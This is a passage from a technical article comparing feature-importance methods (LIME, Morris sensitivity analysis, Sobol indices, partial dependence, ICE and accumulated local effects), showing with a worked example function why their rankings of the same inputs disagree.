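Changing only the kernel width changes the ranking. Of the three features with any effect, x4 ranks first and x1 last with a narrow kernel, but x1 ranks first at the default width. With a very wide kernel, the interaction disappears because x4 is positive in half of the artificial rows and negative in the other half, so the effects of x3 cancel out.

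Centring the draws on the instance would remove this effect. The average of x4 among the weighted rows would stay at 0.5, so the coefficients would be 3, 0, 4 and 8 at any width. This holds because the function contains nothing more complicated than squares and products of two features. For a wavy function like Kopper's, the coefficients would still depend on the width.

With the default bins and the default width, the coefficients change to 1, −1.67, 0.12 and 0.12, counting a value on the edge of a bin as part of the lower bin. x2 goes from no effect to the largest effect because 5x2² is lower on average in the bin next to zero than in the other three. If x1 were 0.51 instead of 0.5, it would be in the top bin and its coefficient would rise from 1 to 3.

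### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of artificial rows grows. They analysed a simplified version with normally distributed data, quartile bins and no complexity penalty. For a linear model in which feature j has slope a(j), their result amounts to

β(j) = a(j) × [ m_in(j) − m_out(j) ]

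where m_in(j) is the weighted average of feature j among the artificial rows in the instance's bin, and m_out(j) is its weighted average among the rest. A feature the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its coefficient also approaches zero. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many.

The bracket can differ between features, which affects the ranking. Garreau and von Luxburg tried LIME on the model 10x1 − 10x2, with eight other features that had no effect. The coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the model is equally sensitive to both. They concluded that users should not take the exact values too seriously.

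The bracket can also be zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the instance's value of 0.5 lies in a bin from 0 to 0.67. The weighted rows centre on 0.5 with a very narrow kernel and on 0 with a very wide one. At a width of about 0.69, they centre on 0.34, the middle of the bin, so the averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. In the experiment with 10x1 − 10x2, changing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x2 from the explanation but not x1.

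This failure does not occur with the package's defaults. Garreau and von Luxburg weighted rows by their actual distance from the instance, whereas the package's weights depend only on whether each feature is in the same bin as the instance. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default method and finds that for a linear model, the number of bins can reduce a feature's coefficient to zero, but the width cannot. With five bins and symmetric data, a feature's average is the same inside the middle bin as outside it, so a value in that bin gets a coefficient of zero. For nonlinear models, changing the width can still reverse a coefficient's sign.

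### Why a good fit is not enough

The package reports a local R² with each explanation. This is the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]² / Σ π(z) [ f(z) − f̄ ]²

where f̄ is the weighted average output. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant.

Molnar thinks measures of fit like this give a good idea of how reliable an explanation is. Kopper is more sceptical, and rightly points out that an extremely narrow kernel can produce an excellent fit to almost nothing but the instance. A low R² is still a useful warning that the surrogate misses much of what the model does. In the example function, the default width gives an R² of 0.39, because a straight line cannot reproduce the square or the product.

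A high R² shows that the surrogate fits the chosen neighbourhood, but not that the neighbourhood suits the user's question. With a very narrow kernel, the surrogate for the example function has an R² of 1.00 and a coefficient of 0 for x2. This is correct for tiny changes in x2, but moving x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 5, more than the same change in x1 does. R² also measures the fit on artificial rows, some of which may be impossible in reality.

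Better surrogates can improve the fit, but the user still has to choose the kernel width. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes HF-LIME, which cut the typical error from 0.072 to 0.009 for a random forest trained on diabetes data, with a kernel width of 0.1.

Patel found that R² can also fail to reflect changes in an explanation. Patel used a random forest that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. LIME's coefficients for age changed, but local R² stayed almost constant. The evidence is limited because the coefficient changed by more than LIME's ordinary run-to-run variation in only two of the six banding schemes.

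### Turning LIME's coefficients into a global ranking

LIME has no agreed rule for combining its coefficients into a global ranking. Ribeiro and colleagues designed their square-root formula for text and left an equivalent for images to future work, because a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. For tabular data, averaging the absolute coefficients is a natural choice, but the result depends on all the settings above. The table shows these averages over all inputs to the example function.

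| LIME settings | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow kernel, no bins | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Default width, no bins | 3 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Default width, quartile bins | 2 | 1.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Very wide kernel, no bins | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME ranks x2 first and x1 last with the narrow kernel. With the default width, it ranks x1 first and x2 second, with or without bins, which is the same order as SHAP. The less local version of LIME agrees better with SHAP here because SHAP also compares the instance with the whole range of the data.

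Limiting the number of features in each explanation can distort the average further. If LIME keeps two features per row, a feature that always ranks a close third gets a global score of zero. It then ranks below a feature that is in the top two for one row out of a hundred.

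## Morris sensitivity analysis: changing one input at a time across the whole range

Morris sensitivity analysis measures slopes, as LIME does when it uses no bins, but it takes much larger steps and starts them from points scattered over the whole input range.

Morris designed the method for screening, or finding the inputs that matter before spending computing time on a detailed study of them. A simulation of a building or a chemical reaction may take minutes per run and have dozens of uncertain inputs. According to *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, an advantage of Morris's method is that it doesn't need to assume that only a few inputs matter, that the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, or that a simple polynomial can approximate the simulation. Making such assumptions is one way to get by with few runs.

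When screening inputs, people often worry more about missing an important one than about keeping a useless one, because nobody investigates an input after discarding it (Woods and Lewis, 2015, *Design of Experiments for Screening*).

### Trajectories and elementary effects

For a model with k inputs, the method works as follows:

1. Scale each input so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and allow it only p equally spaced values, called levels. With four levels, these are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
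2. Pick a random starting point on this grid and run the model.
3. Pick an input at random, move it up or down by a fixed step Δ, and run the model again.
4. From the new point, move another input, and continue until every input has moved once. These k + 1 runs form a trajectory.
5. Repeat from new random starting points until there are r trajectories.

The usual step is Δ = p / [2(p − 1)], where p is the number of levels and is even. This is slightly more than half the input's range. With four levels the step is 2/3, so an input at 0 or 1/3 can only move up, and an input at 2/3 or 1 can only move down.

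Each step gives one elementary effect, the change in output divided by the change in input:

EE(i) = [ f(x1, …, xi + Δ, …, xk) − f(x1, …, xi, …, xk) ] / Δ

For a downward step, Δ is negative in both places. Because the inputs run from 0 to 1, an elementary effect is the change in output per full range of the input. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (Garcia Sanchez, Lacarrière and colleagues, 2012) reports an average effect of 470,000 kilowatt-hours a year for the height of an apartment building, which is the extra heating needed when the height goes from 9 metres to 27.

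The method takes r(k + 1) runs in total. Measuring every effect from its own starting point would take 2rk runs, almost twice as many for a model with many inputs. A trajectory saves runs because each step starts where the previous one ended. Morris used three or four trajectories, according to Woods and Lewis. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, give 10 to 50 as typical. They also suggest generating 500 to 1,000 possible trajectories and running the model only on the ten or so that lie farthest apart, which covers the input range better without extra runs.

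The example function has inputs between −1 and 1, so its four levels are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the step is 4/3. The table shows one trajectory and gives effects per unit of input. Effects per full range would be twice as large.

| Run | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Output | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.22 | |
| 2 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 | 1 | −10.44 | x3: 8 |
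| 3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | 1 | −6.44 | x1: 3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | 4.22 | x4: −8 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 | 8.67 | x2: 3.33 |

In the second run, x3 moves down by 1.33 and the output falls by 10.67, so the effect of x3 is 8. The effect of x4 is −8 because x3 has already moved to −1. If x4 had moved first, while x3 was still at 1/3, its effect would have been 2.67. A single trajectory can therefore be misleading, so the method summarises many.

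### μ, μ* and σ

Morris summarised each input's elementary effects by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. Positive and negative effects cancel in μ. For x2, a step from −1 to 1/3 has an effect of −3.33 and a step from −1/3 to 1 has an effect of +3.33, so μ is zero even though x2 affects the output.

A careful reader could still spot x2, because its σ is large. But this means reading two numbers together for every input and every output, which becomes impractical for large models. Campolongo and colleagues had a model of atmospheric chemistry with 56 inputs and five outputs. They introduced μ*, the mean of the absolute effects, so that one number would be enough for a ranking:

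μ*(i) = ( |EE(i, 1)| + |EE(i, 2)| + … + |EE(i, r)| ) / r

Here EE(i, t) is the effect of input i in trajectory t. Taking absolute values loses the direction of the effect, but μ can still be calculated from the same runs. If μ* equals the absolute value of μ, all the effects had the same sign.

Averaged over the whole grid, the scores for the example function are:

| Feature | μ | μ* | σ | σ/μ* |
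|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 5.33 | 5.96 | 1.12 |
| x4 | 0 | 5.33 | 5.96 | 1.12 |

Inputs x3 and x4 tie for the highest μ*, followed by x2 and then x1. Mean absolute SHAP value ranks the four inputs in the reverse order.

A small sample can rank the inputs differently. The effect of x3 is ±8 when x4 is at either end of its range and ±2.67 when x4 is at one of the two middle levels. With four trajectories, the chance that x4 is at a middle level every time x3 moves is 1 in 16. In that case, the estimate of μ* for x3 is 2.67, and x3 ranks below x1 and x2. With ten trajectories, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000.

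The number of grid levels also affects the results, however many trajectories are used. The next table gives μ* for the example function on each grid, using the usual step for that grid.

| Levels | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.67 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.67 | 4.44 |

With two levels, x2 can only be −1 or 1, and 5x2² has the same value at both, so μ* and σ are zero and x2 looks irrelevant. With six levels, x2 and x1 swap ranks. x3 and x4 rank highest on every grid, but the order of the other inputs changes. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues concluded from their own results that a precise ranking is not meaningful, but the method can sort inputs into groups of similar importance.

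### Curvature or interaction?

If an input's effect is the same everywhere, σ is zero. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues use the ratio σ/μ* as a rule of thumb. When it is below 0.1, the output is almost linear in the input. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the output probably moves in one direction as the input increases, and between 0.5 and 1 it moves almost entirely in one direction. Above 1, the input has a strongly nonlinear effect that changes direction, or it interacts with other inputs.

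In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) applied the Morris method to a simple model of a river and a dyke. The model has eight inputs, and five trajectories took 45 runs. For the height of the flood above the dyke, five inputs mattered, and their σ was far below their μ*, which indicated roughly linear effects. For the cost of the dyke, the four most influential inputs had a σ about as large as their μ*. The river's length, width and upstream level had no influence on either output, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed these three inputs before doing analyses that needed more model runs.

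A high σ does not show whether the cause is curvature or an interaction. In the example function, x2 has a σ of 3.33 because its term is a curve. It would have the same μ, μ* and σ if its effect were instead a straight line with a slope of 3.33 or −3.33, depending on whether some other feature was on or off, and each case were equally common. InterpretML's *Morris Sensitivity Analysis* describes this limitation as a tradeoff for the method's speed.

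Changing two inputs together can separate the two causes. The second-order elementary effect is the change in output when both inputs move, minus the changes when each moves alone, all divided by the product of the two steps. In the example function, it is 8 for x3 and x4 and zero for every other pair, so the σ of x2 must come from curvature. However, this method needs about k²r runs. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues would have needed 5,760 runs for all 24 of their inputs, so they analysed only 12.

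They also tried taking the logarithm of the output. If heating demand is roughly floor area times demand per square metre, the logarithm turns the product into a sum and removes the interaction. The choice of output also matters for classifiers. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability along an S-shaped curve, so every σ is zero for the weighted sum but not for the probability.

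### From simulations to trained models

Most trained models run much faster than a simulation, so sampling error is less of a problem. For a model with 30 features, 1,000 trajectories take 31,000 runs, which often finish in seconds. Choosing which inputs to run the model on is harder.

Engineers screening a simulation set each input's range by what is physically possible or by how uncertain the value is. For a trained model, the obvious choice is the smallest and largest values in the data, but then a single faulty reading can change the scores. Suppose heart rates run from 50 to 120 beats per minute and a model adds 2 points for each beat, so μ* is 140 points over the full range. If a faulty sensor records one heart rate of 300, μ* rises to 500, although the model has not changed.

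Measuring effects per unit of input would fix this example, but only because the model is linear. In the example function, a single row of data with an x2 of 3 would change the levels of x2 to −1, 0.33, 1.67 and 3, and raise its μ* per unit from 3.33 to 10. x2 would move from third place to first, whichever unit is used. In a data set of 1,000 rows, the same outlier would raise x2's mean absolute SHAP value only from about 1.28 to 1.33, and x2 would stay in second place. Limiting the range to, for example, the 1st to the 99th percentile makes Morris less sensitive to such outliers.

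Even without outliers, the ranking depends on the ranges, so an input can correctly rank high in one situation and low in another. Garcia Sanchez and colleagues analysed their building twice, using wide ranges to represent a building nobody had inspected and narrow ones to represent a building after a detailed energy audit. Insulation thickness was one of the more influential inputs with the wide ranges, but it had almost no influence with the narrow ones because it could vary only between 9 and 10 centimetres.

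The grid can have a different number of levels for each feature, so a yes-no feature can have two. A feature with several unordered categories, such as occupation, is harder to handle. Numbering the occupations imposes a meaningless order, and giving each one its own yes-no column lets a trajectory create people with two occupations, as LIME can. Salesforce's *Morris sensitivity analysis*, another implementation for trained models, accepts only continuous features.

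A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds and jumps at each one. Suppose heart rate ranges from 50 to 120, and a tree predicts 10 if it is above 100 and 2 otherwise. The four Morris levels are about 50, 73, 97 and 120. A step from 50 to 97 leaves the prediction unchanged, and a step from 73 to 120 raises it by 8. With a step of 0.1 beats, only about 1 in 700 starting points would cross the threshold, so ten trajectories would almost certainly give heart rate a score of zero. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) warn in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that tree-based models do especially badly with derivative-based sensitivity measures for the same reason.

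Morris's large steps avoid most of this problem, but they can miss an effect confined to a narrow range. If the tree predicted 10 only for heart rates between 80 and 90, none of the four levels would fall in that interval, and heart rate would score exactly zero with any number of trajectories. Repeating the analysis with a different number of levels is a quick way to check for this.

Morris's method varies the features independently, so it can create unrealistic or impossible rows, as marginal SHAP and LIME can. It also samples extreme values far more often than they occur in the data. On a four-level grid, two of each feature's four levels are its minimum and maximum, so with ten features only about 1 starting point in 1,000 has no feature at an extreme. The scores may therefore depend heavily on how the model behaves where it had little or no training data.

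Sun, Santner and Dean extended Morris's design to non-rectangular input regions, so it can exclude such combinations. Simpler fixes can interfere with the design. In *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a physiology simulator, pulse pressure was limited, so some steps in blood pressure were no longer strictly one at a time.

### Comparison with Sobol indices

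Sobol indices measure importance by variance, as Shapley effects do. The first-order index of a feature is the share of the output's variance that the feature explains by itself:

S(i) = Var( E[ f | xi ] ) / Var(f)

The total index also includes every interaction that involves the feature. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other features are known:

T(i) = E[ Var( f | all features except xi ) ] / Var(f)

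In the example function, the first-order indices are 0.24 for x1, 0.18 for x2 and zero for x3 and x4, because neither x3 nor x4 affects the average output by itself. The total indices are 0.24, 0.18, 0.58 and 0.58. They add up to more than 1 because the indices for x3 and x4 both include the whole interaction, whereas Shapley effects would split it between them.

The total Sobol indices put x3 and x4 first, as Morris's method does, but they rank x1 above x2. Morris's method also ranks x1 above x2 with six or more levels, but not with four. Unlike μ*, a Sobol index can be read as a share of the output's variance, and comparing a feature's first-order and total indices shows whether it interacts with other features.

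The main disadvantage of variance-based indices is the number of model runs they need, which Iooss and Lemaître put at about 10,000 to estimate one input's index to within 10%. For the chemistry model with 56 inputs, where each run took one to five minutes, that would have meant more than a year of computing. Campolongo and colleagues instead used Morris's method with ten trajectories, or 570 runs. They then checked the result by computing variance-based indices for two groups of inputs, which takes far fewer runs than computing one for each input. The 14 inputs that Morris's method had ranked lowest accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each of the five outputs.

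They also compared μ* with total Sobol indices on a 20-input function that Morris had used in 1991. The two measures were roughly proportional, even though μ* took 210 runs and the Sobol indices took 21,504. Francom and Nachtsheim found similar agreement on a ten-input model of how metals deform. With 44 runs, Morris's method picked out inputs 6, 3 and 7. Sobol indices ranked the same three first, with input 6 alone explaining about 70% of the variance.

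Many researchers therefore use Morris's method to discard unimportant inputs, then Sobol indices to measure the rest. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), which simulates the production of blood cells, gives its large number of inputs as the reason for starting with Morris's method. For a trained model that runs quickly and has a few dozen features, saving computation matters much less, and computing Sobol indices directly may be practical.

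### Accuracy with few runs

van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*, tested Morris's method against nine alternatives, including Sobol indices and the importance scores built into random forests. They left out SHAP, partly because it needs a trained model and its training data. In the accuracy test, they generated random linear functions with up to 8,192 features, many of which had no effect, and compared each method's ranking with the true coefficients. Morris's method and linear regression were the clear winners, even with many features and few samples.

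The test was very favourable to both because the function was linear. In a linear function, every elementary effect of an input equals that input's coefficient, so a single trajectory ranks the inputs perfectly. The result shows that Morris's method works with large numbers of features, but it is only weak evidence of the method's accuracy on models with curves and interactions.

Their other test used 24 nonlinear functions with between 2 and 64 features. Morris's scores changed less with the sample size than those of any other method. Since the true importances were unknown, van Stein and colleagues compared each method's scores with those it gave on the largest sample. They point out that a method that always gave the same answer would do well on this test without being correct.

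Woods and Lewis provide a harder test, using a nonlinear function with 20 inputs, of which six matter. Morris's method found three of the six with 42 runs and five with 84, and it still missed one with 210. It never selected an input that did not matter. A method that fits a smooth statistical model to the outputs found all six with 41 runs. This was one function and one sample for each design, but missing an important input is the more harmful kind of error in screening. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a variant that takes extra elementary effects for the inputs that look least influential, which makes it less likely to discard an important one.

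## Partial dependence plots: the average response to one feature

A partial dependence plot graphs the model's average prediction at each value of a feature, so it shows where in the feature's range the average prediction changes and in which direction. Morris's μ* measures only how much the feature changes the output.

### Computing the curve

The partial dependence of a model f on feature j is

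PD(x_j) = E[ f(x_j, X_rest) ]

This is SHAP's marginal value function with only feature j known. With n rows of data, the estimate is

PD(x_j) ≈ [ f(x_j, row 1's other values) + … + f(x_j, row n's other values) ] / n

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, set out the computation in steps. For heart rate, they would be:

1. Choose a grid of values, such as 50, 60 and so on up to 120.
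2. Copy the data and set heart rate to 50 in every row, leaving the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on all the altered rows and average the predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each grid value, then plot the averages against heart rate.

With eight grid values and 1,000 patients, this takes 8,000 runs of the model.

Practitioners disagree about whether to compute the plot from the rows that trained the model or from rows held back from training. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, using simulations where they knew the true curves. In theory, held-back rows avoid a bias that training rows can introduce, but that bias was negligible in the simulations, and having more rows mattered more. The training set is usually larger, so it is usually the better choice.

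A partial dependence plot can be unreliable at feature values that are rare in the data, and averaging over more rows doesn't fix this. In a model of bicycle rentals from Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, predicted rentals fall as the wind gets stronger, then stay level between 25 and 35 km/h. Molnar suspects that the model had too few very windy days to learn from.

### From a curve to a ranking

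A flat curve means changing the feature does not change the average prediction. Greenwell and colleagues therefore score a numerical feature by the standard deviation of its curve over the grid. For a categorical feature, they use the curve's range divided by four, which is a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

One test of ranking features by partial dependence used a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, built from many small decision trees. Such models have their own importance scores, based on how much each feature improves the trees' splits. The partial dependence scores and the model's own scores both put overall quality, neighbourhood and living area in the top three, but ordered the last two differently.

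The two formulas can give the same feature very different importance scores. Suppose smoking adds 10 points to a patient's risk score, and age adds points linearly, up to 20 for the oldest patient compared with the youngest. The importance score for age is about 5.8. If the software treats smoking as a category, smoking scores 10/4, or 2.5, and ranks below age. If the data record smoking as 0 or 1 and the software treats it as a number, smoking scores 7.1, the standard deviation of the two grid values, and ranks above age. Users of the R package vip can change both formulas, according to the documentation of its function *vi_firm*.

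Using the range for every feature would remove this inconsistency but give more weight to rare extremes. For example, if feature A raises the prediction steadily by 6 over its range, its curve has a standard deviation of 1.7. If feature B adds 10, but only in the top 2% of its range, its curve has a standard deviation of 1.4. Switching from standard deviation to range would therefore move B ahead of A.

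The score also depends on the grid. According to *Feature Importance*, a set of notes on Molnar's textbook, a grid of unique values gives a value that occurs once the same weight as a common one. Suppose 99 of 100 patients take none of a drug, and the other takes a dose that raises the prediction by 20. The drug scores 14 if the two grid values count equally, but 2 if they are weighted by the number of patients. Spacing the grid by quantiles, so that each step covers the same number of rows, reduces this problem.

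### Partial dependence on the example function

For the example function, the curves follow directly from the formula.

| Feature | Partial dependence | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3x1 + 5/3, a straight line | 1.73 | 6 |
| x2 | 5x2², a parabola | 1.49 | 5 |
| x3 | 5/3, a flat line | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 5/3, a flat line | 0 | 0 |

Setting x3 to 1 in every row turns the product 8x3x4 into 8x4, which averages zero because x4 is negative as often as it is positive. The average is also zero at every other value of x3. The term with the largest coefficient therefore averages out, and x3 and x4 get the same score as a feature the model ignores, although Morris's method ranks them first.

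If the features are independent and the grid follows the distribution of the data, the variance of a feature's partial dependence curve divided by the variance of the model's output is the feature's first-order Sobol index. Ranking features by the standard deviation of their curves then gives the same order as ranking them by this index.

With real data, the curve for x3 would not be perfectly flat, because its slope is eight times the sample average of x4, which is rarely exactly zero. With 100 rows, x3 would get a score of about 0.2 on average. The curve for x1 would have exactly the right shape with any number of rows, because the other terms only move it up or down. Heiß and colleagues proved that this holds for any feature without interactions.

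### Looking behind the average

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show the predictions for each row before averaging. They take no extra runs of the model, because the partial dependence curve is their average.

In the example function, the ICE curves for x1 are parallel lines with a slope of 3. The curves for x3 are lines with a slope of 8x4, so the slope is 4 for a row where x4 is 0.5 and −4 for a row where x4 is −0.5. These lines fan out around their average, which is flat. Curves that are not parallel indicate an interaction.

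ICE curves can also rank the features, and vip offers this as an option. Averaging the standard deviations of the individual curves gives 2.31 for x3 and x4, 1.73 for x1 and 1.49 for x2. This ranking puts x3 and x4 first instead of last and matches the order of the total Sobol indices.

A two-feature partial dependence plot can show which feature interacts with x3, which the fan for x3 does not, because it fixes two features and averages over the rest. For x3 and x4, the result is 8x3x4 + 5/3, a saddle-shaped surface that is high in two opposite corners and low in the other two. Greenwell and colleagues use averages of this kind to measure the strength of interactions. But plotting all 435 pairs in a model with 30 features would take 174 million runs, with 20 grid values per feature and 1,000 rows.

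Another option is to split the rows into groups with similar ICE curves and plot the average curve for each group, as in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023). Splitting the example data by whether x4 is positive gives two lines for x3, with slopes of 4 and −4.

*How Much Can We See?* (Szepannek, 2019) introduces a measure of how well partial dependence plots account for a model's predictions. In the example function, the four curves together explain 42% of the output's variance, and the product explains the rest. When the curves explain so little, ranking features by them alone can mislead.

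### When features are correlated

Like marginal SHAP, partial dependence can run the model on unrealistic rows. If a model uses age and weight, and most people in the data are adults, the curve's value at age three is mostly an average of predictions for three-year-olds with adult weights.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested how much this distorts the curve. He generated 200 rows in which x1 and x2 were almost equal, computed the outcome as x1 + x2², and fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve for x1 should have been a straight line, but it was much too high at small values of x1. The average there included rows with a small x1 and a large x2, a combination absent from the data, and the tree's predictions for them were far too high.

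He then added noise to the outcome and fitted small neural networks to 50 new data sets. The networks predicted about as accurately as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Testing a model on realistic rows therefore does not show whether its partial dependence curves are accurate.

The error is sometimes smaller. The simulation study *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found that partial dependence curves were least accurate for unimportant features with a correlation of 0.5 and most accurate for important features with no correlation. The top of a ranking may therefore be more reliable than the bottom.

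The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) concludes that partial dependence and ICE curves are most appropriate for independent inputs. Apley allows one exception for a simple formula of the correct form, which may extrapolate well. With a flexible model, it is hard to know whether predictions for unrealistic rows make sense.

### Accumulated local effects

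Averaging only over real rows near each value of the feature, as conditional SHAP does, is one remedy, but it mixes in the effects of correlated features. The average at age three would reflect the children's low weight as well as their age. In Apley's example, where x2 is almost equal to x1, the curve for x1 would be about x1 + x1², although the true effect is just x1.

Apley's solution was to average changes in the prediction rather than the predictions themselves. He called the result accumulated local effects (ALE), and published a later version of the work with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. The steps are:

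1. Divide the feature's range into K intervals with about the same number of rows in each.
2. For each row, run the model twice, with the feature set to the lower and then the upper edge of the row's interval. Leave its other features as they are.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
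5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

As a formula, the curve at the upper edge of interval m is

ALE(z_m) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(m) − c

where D(k) is the average difference in interval k and c is the constant.

Suppose one of Apley's rows has an x2 of 0.35, and its x1 lies in the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. At the ends of the interval, a perfect model would predict 0.3 + 0.35² and 0.4 + 0.35². The x2 term cancels out, so the difference is 0.1. The model also only has to predict for rows very close to real ones. In the experiment with 50 neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

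For n rows of data, ALE needs 2n model runs, however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs n runs for each grid value. With 1,000 rows and 50 grid values, that is 2,000 runs instead of 50,000. The user has to choose the number of intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which plots ALE curves for a model of patients' relative risk over time, uses 20.

More intervals leave fewer rows in each. With 1,000 rows and 50 intervals, each step of the curve depends on only 20 rows, and errors in early steps carry over into later ones. Heiß and colleagues found that ALE was particularly sensitive to sample size.

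ALE is also harder to interpret than partial dependence. Partial dependence compares the same set of patients at every age, whereas an ALE curve adds up changes measured on different patients, from toddlers to pensioners. The difference between the curve's values at ages 3 and 70 is therefore not the effect of changing any particular patient's age from 3 to 70.

ALE does not solve the problem of hidden interactions either. In the example function, the features are independent, so ALE gives the same curves as partial dependence, apart from a vertical shift, and x3 and x4 still score zero. With correlated features, the two methods can differ. Apley considers the model x1x2, where both features are standard normal and have a correlation of ρ. Partial dependence gives a flat line for x1, and ALE gives the parabola ρ(x1² − 1). If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation of the ALE curve is 0.71, so x1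 counts as important under ALE and irrelevant under partial dependence. Apley calls the choice between them largely academic, because nobody should interpret the single-feature curves of such a model without its interactions, but a ranking based on those curves leaves the interactions out.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, propose two scores to deal with this. One is the variance of the ALE curve, which leaves out most of the effect of interactions. The other adds up the local changes along many separate paths through the data without averaging them first, so it includes interactions. A large gap between the two scores indicates that the feature interacts strongly with others.

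Zhu and Apley compared the path-based score with Shapley values and with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls after shuffling one feature. When the models extrapolated well, the rankings agreed closely. When they extrapolated poorly, the path-based ranking was closer to the one Zhu and Apley considered correct. Researchers other than ALE's inventors have yet to confirm this, but it fits the reason for avoiding unrealistic rows, which is that models can extrapolate poorly to them.

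### How far the curves agree

SHAP and LIME can also produce effect curves, usually by explaining many rows, grouping them by the value of a feature and averaging that feature's attributions within each group. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, did this with 50,000 rows from each of four weather data sets. They compared the results with partial dependence, ALE and, for one model, a method specific to decision trees. Three models were logistic regressions that predicted whether a storm would bring a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. The fourth was a random forest that predicted whether a road surface would freeze.

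The agreement score is 1 minus the root mean squared difference between two curves, averaged over the features, with more weight on those with larger effects. The curves agreed fairly well overall, and better than the rankings did. However, the score can be high simply because the effects are small. Two curves that never differ by more than 0.04 score at least 0.96, even if one rises twice as high as the other.

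Partial dependence agreed least with the other methods, and it seriously underestimated some effects. It did better on the road data, where the features were less correlated, and Flora and colleagues suggest that correlation may be the reason. The road model was also the only random forest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the model. Flora and colleagues used ALE instead of partial dependence in a later guide, *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*.

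The methods disagreed mainly in parts of the range with little data. For example, their curves for the effect of radar reflectivity on the risk of severe hail were similar at low and moderate values but diverged at high values, where there were few storms. All the curves showed the risk rising with reflectivity, so the direction of the effect was clearer than its size.

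## Why the four methods can rank the same inputs differently

The table lists the global scores for the example function, f = 3x1 + 5x2² + 8x3x4. SHAP uses the full background, LIME uses a very narrow kernel and no bins, and Morris's method uses four levels.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, mean absolute value | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.0 | 1.0 | x1, x2, then x3 and x4 |
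| Partial dependence, standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.49 | 0 | 0 | x1, x2, then x3 and x4 |
| LIME, mean absolute coefficient | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | x2, x3 and x4, then x1 |
| Morris, μ* | 3 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | x3 and x4, x2, then x1 |

The rows are on different scales, so only their orders are comparable. SHAP and partial dependence rank the inputs in the same order, Morris's method gives exactly the reverse order, and LIME's order matches none of the others. The scores are exact, so these differences don't come from computing errors or from random variation between runs, which adds to disagreement in practice.

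*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) left the causes of such conflicts to future research. Later work has explained much of what causes them, and in a function this small every difference can be traced to a cause.

### Contribution and slope

SHAP measures how far a feature's value moves the prediction from the average. Morris's method and narrow-kernel LIME measure how fast the output changes as the feature changes. De Carlo and colleagues give the example of the model 100x1 + 50x2 + 50x3, where every feature averages zero. For the row (1, 2, 2), each feature contributes 100, so SHAP ranks them equally. The slopes are 100, 50 and 50, so LIME ranks x1 first. De Carlo's own method ranks x1 last, because a value of 1 is less unusual than a value of 2.

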